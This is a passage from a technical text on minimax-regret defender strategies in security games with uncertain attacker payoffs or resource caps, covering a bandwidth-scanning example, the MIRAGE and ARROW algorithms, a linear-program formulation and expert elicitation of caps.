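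The regret policy balances these errors. Against a cap of 0.039, regret is 0.111 × (x − 0.01), since each unit of scanning produces a net loss of 0.111. Against a cap of 0.3, and for any x above 0.05, regret is (0.45 − x)²/4 − 0.0056. The two regrets are equal, at about 0.016, when x = 0.155, and no cap in between gives a larger regret. This policy cuts the largest regret from 0.027 to 0.016, and it does only 0.002 worse than the Bayesian equilibrium if the uniform prior is right.

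These results depend on the defender's prior being wrong about a loss that varies smoothly. A worse prior could have led the defender to scan 0.01. If every cap were then 0.3, the mistake would add 0.040 to the defender's loss, ten times as much as in the first case.

### Computing regret policies for payoffs and for caps

Researchers have developed regret methods mainly for attackers with uncertain payoffs. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues study a security game with a single attack, in which the defender announces its strategy and knows only a range for each of the attacker's rewards and penalties. They prefer ranges to a prior partly because, in counter-terrorism, assessing the prior can be nearly as hard as assessing the payoffs.

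The problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each combination of payoffs within the ranges. The MIRAGE algorithm starts with a sample of these combinations and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the sample. This regret is a lower bound on the optimum for the full problem. The algorithm then searches the full ranges for the combination that causes that policy the most regret, which gives an upper bound. It adds this combination to the sample and repeats until the bounds meet. This took about ten minutes with 50 targets, and with 20 targets the algorithm came within 5% of the optimum after nine rounds.

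The search for the most damaging combination checks every pair of targets, one that the attacker would choose under the current policy and one under the best alternative. This is feasible because the attacker hits only one target. If the attacker could hit 10 of 20 targets, there would be more than 34 billion pairs of choices.

Uncertain caps allow a simpler method if the game is zero-sum and the list of caps is finite. The defender first solves the game for each known cap c to find the benchmark loss V(c). It then minimises a single number r, subject to

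L(x, y, c) − V(c) ≤ r for every cap c and every action y available at that cap,

where L is the expected loss. This is a linear program like the one for the Bayesian equilibrium, but with one limit on every type's regret in place of a prior-weighted sum. If there are too many actions to list, the defender can add them gradually, as MIRAGE does with payoffs. When item values add up, the most damaging action is easy to find, because the attacker fills the places where its items are most likely to escape. When values interact, as in Wang and Shroff's network, this step can be hard. If the game is not zero-sum, the defender must also decide whether the benchmark is the equilibrium or the commitment solution.

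Attackers also may not play best responses. *Making the most of Our Regrets*, by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, tests models of poacher behaviour on 2,352 attacks recorded in 2012 in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, with the park divided into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. A model of perfectly rational poachers predicted the attacked cells extremely poorly. The best model, which combined patrol coverage, animal density, the penalty and the distance poachers had to travel, ranked an attacked cell above an unattacked one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's algorithm, ARROW, minimises regret against poachers who follow such a model when both players' payoffs are uncertain. A version for resource caps would also have to predict how much of their capacity such poachers use.

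The defender can also use regret to decide what information to collect. In a method by Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, the defender asks an expert whether a payoff lies above the midpoint of its range, choosing the target whose answer is likely to reduce regret most. With 20 targets, one of their quick rules for choosing questions reduced regret much faster than random questions did.

Asking an expert whether the cap exceeds the level at which the best scan changes may reduce regret more than asking whether it exceeds the middle of its range. In the bandwidth example, the best scan switches from 0.01 to 0.30 at a cap of 0.15, so asking whether the cap exceeds 0.15 removes all regret with one question. If the defender instead asks about the middle of the range, 0.1695, and the expert says the cap is higher, the defender scans 0.30 and has no regret, but if the cap is lower, a regret of up to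 0.005 remains.
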